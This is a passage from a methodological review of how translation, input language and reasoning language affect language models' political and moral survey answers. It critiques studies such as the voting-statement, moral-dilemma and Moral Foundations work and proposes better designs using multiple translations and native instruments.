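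The main exception is *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025), which found very few differences between languages. It used 239 statements from European voting advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. On the overall left–right measure, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English. Answers did differ on a few individual issues. For instance, those in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection than those in English.

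Several features of this study make shifts harder to find, whatever their cause:

- Weeber and colleagues began with 15 models and dropped nine whose answers changed too easily with the wording. A translation is also a change of wording, so the filter probably removed the models most prone to translation artifacts, and perhaps some that really do respond differently to different languages.
- They averaged each answer over several phrasings, which evens out some accidents of wording.
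- They reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement. A model that moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" changes its Political Compass score but would show no change here.
- For some statements a given language has the original text, and for others a translation. An effect of translated wording would partly cancel out in the average. In the Political Compass, the English is always the original.

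The studies also cover different languages. Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian stood out in the 14-language study, and none of them is among the five Western languages in the voting-statement study. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its results differed significantly in 19 of 91 language pairs on the Political Compass's social axis, but on no issue in the voting statements. Only ten of the 91 pairs are between the five Western languages, so both results could be right.

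Translation quality therefore doesn't explain the disagreement well, since studies using official texts and studies using machine translations both found large differences. Sensitivity to wording, the choice of languages and the answer format probably each explain part of it. Levy Yeyati's team could test the effect of answer format without running new prompts, by recoding their data as agree or disagree and counting how many of the 13 robust shifts remain.

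Weeber and colleagues also ran an experiment that largely avoids the translation problem. They trained two models on English statements from party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one version and right-wing answers in another. The models' opinions moved by similar amounts in all five languages. Each model answers the same Italian text, for example, before and after training, so a flaw in the Italian can't cause the change, although it could make the change somewhat larger or smaller. This is strong evidence that political opinions can transfer between languages in those two models, but it doesn't show that the models held the same opinions in every language before training.

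### Changing the language of the reasoning

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (January 2026) applies a similar idea to moral dilemmas, keeping the text fixed and changing the language in which the model reasons. In one of its stories, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. When the story and the reasoning were both in English, the verdict was that she had acted wrongly. When both were in Chinese, the verdict was that she had not, on the grounds that sharing a shower can be awkward in a Chinese family. Because the story's text and the reasoning language both changed, this comparison alone can't show which one affected the verdict.

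The researchers separated them by testing all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. They used 847 English dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas of Chinese origin, each with a translation into the other language. An instruction told the model to think only in English or only in Chinese. Thirteen models took part, and nine of them completed all four combinations. The outcome was the share of stories in which the model judged the author to be in the wrong:

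effect of reasoning language = average change in this share, ignoring its direction, when the reasoning language changes and the story text stays the same

The effect of the input language is calculated the same way, by changing the language of the story and keeping the reasoning language fixed. For the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.2 percentage points, and changing the input language moved it by 3.5. For the dilemmas of Chinese origin, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3.

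Translation errors can directly distort only the input effect, because replacing an English story with a Chinese one also replaces the original with a translation. When the model reads the same English story twice, reasoning once in English and once in Chinese, a mistranslated story can't cause any difference in the results. Half of the Reddit comparisons between reasoning languages work this way. The other half use the translated Chinese story, and a flaw in it might matter more when the model reasons in Chinese than when it reasons in English.

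Other things can still affect the reasoning result. The instruction describes the model as a native Chinese speaker, so the model may be playing a role. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, counted in characters. In a small trial with 30 stories and three models, instructions to answer in Chinese but keep English moral standards removed only 12% to 33% of the changed verdicts. Some models also did not follow the instruction to reason in English when the story was in Chinese. Among the six that nearly always followed it, the gap was narrower, at 5.2 points against 3.5.

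The main figures also don't match the paper's tables. Applying the stated formula to the published shares for the Reddit dilemmas gives an effect of about 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for input language. For Grok 4, the share changes by at least 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, but in another table only 12% of its verdicts changed. These numbers can't both be right if they cover the same stories. The reasoning effect is larger in both calculations, but the claim that it is "twice as large" needs to be checked against the raw data.

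On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story language altered an average of 18.3% of individual verdicts, and changing the reasoning language altered 17.8%. On the dilemmas of Chinese origin, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. Changing the story language therefore alters at least as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language, but the changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out, whereas reasoning in Chinese tends to make verdicts more lenient. Small differences in wording would be expected to change verdicts in both directions. Testing an English paraphrase of each story would have shown how many verdicts change for that reason alone.

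### A Google Translate replication

For the first version of the Reddit dilemmas, the language model DeepSeek-R1 translated the stories and adapted them culturally. The researchers later repeated the experiment with Google Translate. In the eight models that completed all the combinations, the reasoning effect was 7.8 points and the input effect 3.4, close to the original result. They conclude that the translation system does not explain why reasoning language has the larger effect.

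This is true, but translation could hardly have changed the reasoning effect. A better test is the overall shift when both the story and the reasoning change from English to Chinese, because that shift includes the translation. The models judged authors to be in the wrong 5.6 points less often in Chinese with DeepSeek-R1's translation, and 2.6 points less often with Google Translate's. The researchers describe the Google Translate result as close to the original. The difference of 2.9 points is within what chance could produce (95% interval −0.02 to 7.4), but the estimate of the language shift still fell by half.

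Cultural adaptation may be one reason. In a Reddit post, someone complains about a sister-in-law who lives at home while the mother-in-law pays many of her bills. In the researchers' English gloss of the Chinese version, the sister-in-law is around sixty and still "lies flat", slang for refusing to make an effort. The English extract gives neither detail. These details make the complaint seem more justified, so a model could side with the poster in Chinese because the story has changed. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the leniency shift becoming smaller when the translator had no instruction to adapt.

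The paper also gives four direct arguments against translation artifacts, the most striking of which compares two effect sizes. Language models rated the moral content of each story in both languages, and translation changed the average rating by less than 0.025 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The paper contrasts this with observed effects above 1.6. But those effects (1.64 and 2.06) measure how much more lenient the models were than people. The effect size for the shift between English and Chinese is −0.64.

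Even 0.64 and 0.025 aren't comparable, because 0.64 is measured against the spread between models and 0.025 against the spread of ratings. The models' language shifts have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the 2.9-point change that came with a new translator is about 0.3 on the scale used for 0.64. The average rating can also stay nearly the same when many ratings change in opposite directions.

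Another argument is that the dilemmas of Chinese origin had more faithful translations (similarity 0.79 against 0.71) but produced larger effects. In the paper's own figures, however, both language effects were slightly smaller for these dilemmas, and only the leniency relative to people was larger. The ratings of moral content also correlated above 0.8 between the two languages, which shows that most stories kept their main themes, but a single added detail can still change a verdict.

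The last argument, based on how differently the models reacted, rules out only a uniform translation effect. An artifact can affect each model differently. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 moved in opposite directions on the same French text, and two models could react just as differently to the sister-in-law's age.

### What a second translation can rule out

It is tempting to conclude that a shift which survives a second translation is not an artifact. Suppose *L* is the language effect, *s* is any distortion that both comparisons share, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the effects of faults peculiar to each translation:

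shift with translation 1 = L + s + u₁

shift with translation 2 = L + s + u₂

Subtracting one translation's shift from the other's leaves only *u*₁ − *u*₂. If the shifts came entirely from faults specific to each text, two independent translations should give unrelated results. The official and DeepL versions give closely matching results, which is strong evidence against that explanation. The agreement shows that *L* + *s* is not zero for several models, but not how much of the sum is *L*.

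The two Spanish translations could share errors even though DeepL worded most of the statements differently from the official version. If an English statement is ambiguous, two translators can choose different words and still settle on the same wrong meaning. The paper describes retranslating the statements, but if the answer labels stayed the same, a label that is too strong in Spanish would distort both results. A problem with the English wording would also affect both shifts, since they use the same English score.

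**Shared translationese.** The official and DeepL texts were both translated from English, so both may contain English patterns. If these patterns pulled answers towards the English ones, they could only shrink the measured shifts. If they pulled answers towards the middle, that might explain GPT-3.5, whose French scores (−0.87 and 0.31) lie near the centre of both axes. It can't easily explain GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 or Mistral Large, which moved further from the centre in French on both axes, so there is a fairly good case that something other than translationese caused their shifts.

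The English answers come from the main session, while the answers to the DeepL versions come from separate, possibly later ones. If a company adjusted a model between sessions, the DeepL shift would include the effect of that change. This would more often make the two results differ than agree, so it doesn't much undermine the 12 shifts that survived. It matters more for the shifts that changed, such as GPT-3.5's, which disappeared, because both the wording and the session were different.

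The evidence covers few languages. Spanish and French are among the easiest languages to translate English into, and DeepL handles both well. Close agreement between two good French translations may not carry over to a language like Zulu. The dilemma study covers only English and Chinese.

The count of 12 out of 13 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Five of the 13 shifts come from GPT-3.5. Three compare Spanish with French, and those follow arithmetically from the two comparisons with English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude only that the official translations are not the sole explanation.

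### Several translations per language

A better study would use several versions in each language, as suggested earlier, and estimate how much they differ. Each score then has three parts:

score = average for the language + deviation of this version + run-to-run noise

The spread between versions shows how much the wording matters, and the spread between runs of the same version shows the noise.

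The published data allow a rough estimate for the French economic axis. The squared difference between a model's official and DeepL scores averages 0.50 over the five models. Half of that, 0.25, estimates the variance of a single version's score. Single runs have a variance of about 0.2, and averaging four runs reduces this to 0.05. That leaves 0.20 for the wording. If English wordings vary as much as French ones, the standard error of a shift with *V* versions per language and *R* runs per version is:

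standard error = √(2 × (0.20/V + 0.20/(V × R)))

| Versions per language | Runs per version | Prompts for one model, two languages | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 496 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100 | 12,400 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 4 | 2,480 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 4 | 4,960 | 0.22 |

Increasing the number of runs of a single version from 4 to 100 hardly reduces the uncertainty. Running five versions four times each halves it and takes a fifth as many prompts as 100 runs. With a single version, a shift has to exceed about 1.4 points before it can be distinguished from differences in wording. Of the five official economic shifts between English and French, only those of GPT-3.5 (4.78) and GPT-5.2 (−1.72) are that large. The estimate comes from one pair of translations and five models, so the threshold could easily be 1 point or 2 points instead.

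The versions have to be independent for this to work. Three or four translators could work from the English without seeing each other's drafts or the official text, and the researcher could add a machine translation if native speakers review it. The English also needs several versions, written by people rather than produced by translating the text into another language and back. Before any model answers the items, bilingual reviewers would reject versions that change an item's meaning, so that nobody can discard a translation because of its results. The researcher would also vary the answer labels separately from the statements, and mix all versions in random order within one session.

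Repeating the calculation for each statement shows where to look for problems. If a model's answers to one statement vary widely across the Spanish versions, the translators probably understood it differently or chose words of different strength. If the answers are similar across the Spanish versions but differ from those to all the English versions, the cause is either the language or an error that every translator made, and a reviewer should check the English statement for ambiguity.

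For models that reason before answering, an extra condition in which they read the English statements and reason in Spanish would be useful. A shift in that condition can't come from a translated statement. If a shift appears only with the Spanish text, it may come from the language of the statement or from something all the translations share.

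## Instruments written in the target language

Even several good Spanish translations of an English questionnaire will cover only what its writers thought worth asking. Researchers can avoid this by starting from items originally written in Spanish, but then there is no source version, so they cannot compare the two languages item by item.

### Native, adapted and decentered items

An official Chinese translation of the invented item "Adult children should come home for Thanksgiving" would keep the holiday, so Chinese readers would be answering about a foreign custom. A local adaptation would sound more natural by replacing Thanksgiving with the Spring Festival, but it might also make the duty stronger, because missing the Spring Festival could be more serious.

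In *decentering*, two teams draft in English and Chinese at the same time, and either team may change its text until both versions work. They might settle on an item such as "Adult children should visit their parents on important holidays". The items still match and neither text is the source, but the teams tend to drop anything that is easy to express in only one of the languages.

A native author writes an item in Chinese, for instance about whether a working son should give his parents part of his salary, and nobody writes an English counterpart. Native authorship here refers only to the wording, so a Chinese psychologist can write idiomatic items for a moral theory from the United States.

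### Matched items or natural ones

A translated item has a counterpart in the source language, so a researcher can at least ask whether the two are equivalent. Item sets written natively in different languages differ in their topics and in how easy their items are to agree with, which affects the raw scores.

Suppose an English and a Chinese team each write 100 dilemmas in which someone older or more senior gives an order. In both languages, a model sides with the senior person in 80% of family dilemmas and 40% of workplace dilemmas.

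| Set | Family dilemmas | Workplace dilemmas | Model sides with the senior person |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | 30 | 68% |
| Chinese | 30 | 70 | 52% |

The model looks 16 points less deferential in Chinese, although the language made no difference to either kind of dilemma. If both topics are given equal weight, the model scores 60% in each language. But this correction only works if the family dilemmas are equally hard in both sets. It would fail if, for example, parents asked for small favours in the English set and large sacrifices in the Chinese set.

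The dilemmas in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* had a similar imbalance. Those from Reddit were mostly about families, while those of Chinese origin were mostly about institutions. On average, the models judged the story's author to be in the wrong in 39.6% of the Reddit stories and 29.7% of those of Chinese origin. The researchers sensibly base their main claims on comparisons within each set, where the stories stay the same.

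### Linking instruments that don't match

Researchers can put two unmatched instruments on a common scale by adding *anchor items*, a few items that appear in both. Here is an invented example with 15 native items per language and five shared anchors, all rated from 1 to 5:

| Items | English average | Spanish average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Anchors | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

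difference between the native sets = native gap − anchor gap = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

The model's position has shifted by 0.1, and the Spanish items are 0.5 easier to agree with. Both figures assume that the anchors are equivalent in the two languages. If a weak translation raised the Spanish answer to one anchor by a full point, it added 0.2 to the anchor gap, and the real shift is −0.1. Anchors therefore reduce the translation problem to five items, few enough for a team to check thoroughly. The anchors must also measure the same value as the other items, so anchors about obeying parents can't calibrate items about obeying employers.

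With a single model, the calculation is circular because the estimated shift is just the anchor gap, and the 30 native items add nothing. They become useful once other respondents' answers show how much easier one set is than the other. For example, if bilingual people average 0.5 higher on the Spanish items, a researcher can subtract 0.5 from any model's native gap. This assumes that items that are easier for people are also easier for models. It also assumes that bilinguals have the same values in both languages, which is doubtful. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* cites several studies in which people judged moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often in a more utilitarian way.

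The other approach is for experts to code every item on common dimensions, such as how strongly it involves care or authority. A regression then compares items with similar codes:

answer = baseline for the language + weight₁ × code₁ + weight₂ × code₂ + …

The difference between the two baselines is the estimated language effect. No item needs translating, but the coders must apply the codes the same way in both languages. The codes must also cover every difference between the sets that affects the answers, and each code must have the same weight in both languages.

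A code can easily be too broad, as happened with the Reddit and Chinese dilemmas. Five language models rated each story from −2 to 2 on the six moral foundations, and the researchers used the median rating. The authority ratings varied unexpectedly between the two sets, which the researchers traced to "authority" covering both parents and institutions. Splitting it into two codes improved the predictions of the models' verdicts. Other codes may have the same problem without anyone having noticed.

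The coding was only moderately reliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was about 0.63 for both sets. Two people also coded 40 of the harder cases. Kappa, a similar measure, ranged from −0.05 to 0.62 for purity, depending on the annotator.

### CMoralEval

The Chinese dilemmas come from *CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from Chinese sources. It uses 833 episodes of *Observations on Morality*, a television programme in which people tell their moral stories, and 229 examples of moral failings from newspapers and academic papers. Under its rules, an option is morally wrong if it violates one of five principles: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation.

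The wording comes from both ChatGPT 3.5 and human annotators. ChatGPT drafted three scenes for each episode or example. Annotators identified the people involved and the norms each might follow, and ChatGPT then suggested reasons for breaking those norms and helped write the three answer options. The 15 annotators, all university students, checked one another's work, and three experts reviewed the results.

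The reviewers' eight criteria included coherence, grammar and a neutral tone, but not whether a sentence sounded like something a Chinese author would write. CMoralEval's stories and moral principles are Chinese, but a model from an American company drafted much of the text, so some of the Chinese may follow English patterns even though it wasn't translated from English.

Each of the 7,597 scenes produced four questions, 30,388 in total. The model has to say what a person should and should not do, once as someone involved and once as a bystander. Yu and colleagues tested 26 open Chinese models, most of which scored close to the one in three expected from guessing. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores measure agreement with the benchmark's principles, which may differ from Chinese public opinion.

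Yu and colleagues did not test an English version of CMoralEval, so they could not compare native items with translated ones. Its mix of topics would also make it hard to compare with an English benchmark, since 43% of the questions involve professional ethics and only 12% involve family morality.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* tested Chinese dilemmas in both languages and found language effects about as large as those for the Reddit stories. But the researchers had discarded most of the benchmark and rewritten the remaining questions as first-person stories to match the Reddit format, so the Chinese texts were no longer the originals.

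### The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not work equally well everywhere. Iurino and Saucier tested its short form in 27 countries and had difficulty fitting the five intended foundations to the answers. The second version, which Aksoy gave to language models, was meant to travel better. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, describe how they developed it. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

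The lead author drafted 20 to 25 statements per foundation in English, and the other authors added more. After seven meetings, they had a pool of 116, which they reduced in four rounds.

| Countries | Statements at the start | Statements kept for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| United States, India | 116 | 90 |
| United States, India, Iran | 90 | 71 |
| United States, Ecuador, China | 71 | 50, including one new |
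| 19 other countries | 50 | 36 (final version) |

The team used back-translation for the Farsi, Spanish and Mandarin versions in the middle rounds. A professional company translated the statements for the last round, and bilingual researchers checked the translations.

The questionnaire was therefore neither originally written in languages other than English nor decentered. Respondents in other countries influenced which statements were kept, so a statement that worked badly in Farsi could be dropped. But nobody wrote new statements in Farsi, so this process could not add a concern that the authors had overlooked. The authors did revise some of the English, for example changing "Everyone should love their own country" to a statement about loving one's own community.

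The choice of statements can greatly affect how similar two groups appear. In the supplement, the American and Indian averages were almost the same on whether everyone should have equal opportunities in life (4.30 and 4.26 out of 5). On whether the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, the Indian average was almost a point higher (3.40 against 2.43).

Atari and colleagues originally listed 14 statements under equality. The Indian respondents scored 0.42 points higher on average on these statements and, in the same survey, 0.66 points higher on the six equality statements in the final version. The final statements are mostly about equal money and resources, which is a reasonable definition of equality but not the only one. A team writing in Hindi might have chosen a different mix and found a smaller or larger gap.

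In the 19-country survey, five of the six foundations passed the invariance test, which allows up to 25% of the intercepts to differ between countries. Care passed with 5.3% and loyalty with 24.6%, but purity failed with 39.5%. Argentina and Chile had the most deviations on purity. Colombia, Mexico and Peru also answered in Spanish, so if all five countries used the same text, translation alone can't explain why Argentina and Chile deviated most.

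Aksoy's scores all come from this questionnaire and its translations, so they don't measure how the models would respond to moral statements that Spanish or Arabic speakers wrote for themselves.

### Native answers and native statements

Some datasets include answers collected in the target language, but it is unclear whether their questions were written in that language. UniMoral, from which Farid and colleagues took some of their dilemmas, contains human decisions and moral questionnaire scores collected separately in each language. This gives researchers a separate human baseline for Hindi, for example, but the dilemmas that Hindi speakers judged may still have been translated.

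The voting advice statements that Weeber and colleagues used are a clearer case, because each comes from a website made for its own country's voters. Comparing the model's existing answers to original and translated statements would show whether translation made a difference, without any new prompts.

### Fourteen stories in fourteen languages

For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) chose one novel from each of 14 countries with different main languages, including Korea, Egypt, Brazil and Hungary, and took its plot summary from the Wikipedia edition in the country's main language. They translated each summary into the other 13 languages, using Google Translate for Hebrew and DeepL for the rest. This produced 14 originals and 182 translations, a total of 196 passages, with every story in every language.

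For each passage, three people fluent in its language and living in a matching region wrote down the moral of the story, which gave 588 morals. The same story can suggest different morals. In Wu and Piper's example, one reader of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share.

If Koreans read only the Korean story and Egyptians only the Egyptian one, any difference between their morals could come from the stories or from the readers. In the full design, both groups read the same 14 stories, so averaging over the stories gives a fair comparison between the groups. Averaging over the languages gives a fair comparison between the stories. The same logic applies to a model that answers in 14 languages:

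result = overall average + story effect + language effect + translation effect + noise

The translation effect is harder to isolate than the other two. A passage is untranslated only when the story and its readers come from the same country. Koreans who read the Korean story therefore have both an original text and a familiar setting, and the effects of the two could cancel out. One solution would be to translate the Korean summary into another language and back, so that Koreans also read a familiar story in translated Korean.

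To test for a translation effect, Wu and Piper measured the similarity between the morals that two readers drew from the same passage. This similarity did not differ significantly between original and translated passages (p = 0.213).

This result doesn't rule out a translation effect larger than the effect of language. With three readers per passage, there are only 42 pairs of readers for the originals, compared with 546 for the translations. The paper reports the translation effect as −0.0, but the standard error (0.021) and z-value (−1.245) imply about −0.026, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to +0.02. By comparison, morals in the same language were only about 0.01 more similar than morals in different languages. (For that difference, the paper gives a p-value of 0.054 in the text and 0.005 in an appendix.)

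The test also measures only how much readers agree. If readers of an original all conclude that courage pays, and readers of a faulty translation all conclude that obedience pays, agreement within each group is the same and the test does not detect the error. Wu and Piper rightly reason that translation should affect everyone in a language group equally, because they all read the same text. But an error shared by all Hungarian readers could still make the morals they draw differ from those Dutch readers draw.

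GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote a moral for each of the 196 passages, but Wu and Piper did not compare the models' answers to original passages with their answers to translated ones. They found that the models varied less between languages than people did. The average similarity between morals for the same story in different languages was 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for Gemini and about 0.42 for people. In the main prompt, which was in English, they told the model to imagine it had grown up in the relevant country, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the passage's language.

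### Whether local tests agree better with human judgement

The best-known evidence for native tests comes from research on model ability. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that about 61% of the benchmarks were not translated, so writing tests in the target language is common across the field.

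They also ranked 30 models by their scores on several benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two replies is better. The table shows the rank correlations for Chinese. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Test in Chinese | Origin of the questions | Correlation with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, Chinese exam questions | Written in Chinese | 0.68 |
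| MMLU, general knowledge | Machine-translated from English | 0.47 |
| GlobalMMLU, general knowledge | Translated from English by people | 0.49 |
| ARC, science questions | Machine-translated from English | 0.82 |
| MGSM, maths problems | Translated from English | 0.86 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks match human judgement better than translated ones. But this conclusion depends on one native test in one language, and two translated tests did better. A test's content seems to matter at least as much as where it was written. CMMLU and MMLU also contain different questions, so the gap between them may come from content rather than translation. With 30 models, each of these correlations has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so a gap of 0.2 is also uncertain.

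The finding is even harder to apply to values. Users in Chatbot Arena vote for the reply they prefer, and they may prefer a model whose moral views they don't share. A more suitable test of a values instrument would be how well it predicts what models do in ordinary conversations. Researchers could give several models two questionnaires about family duties, one written in Chinese and one translated into it, and then ask the models in Chinese for advice on real family conflicts. Chinese readers could rate how strongly each reply favoured the parents, and the better questionnaire would be the one whose scores were closer to those ratings.
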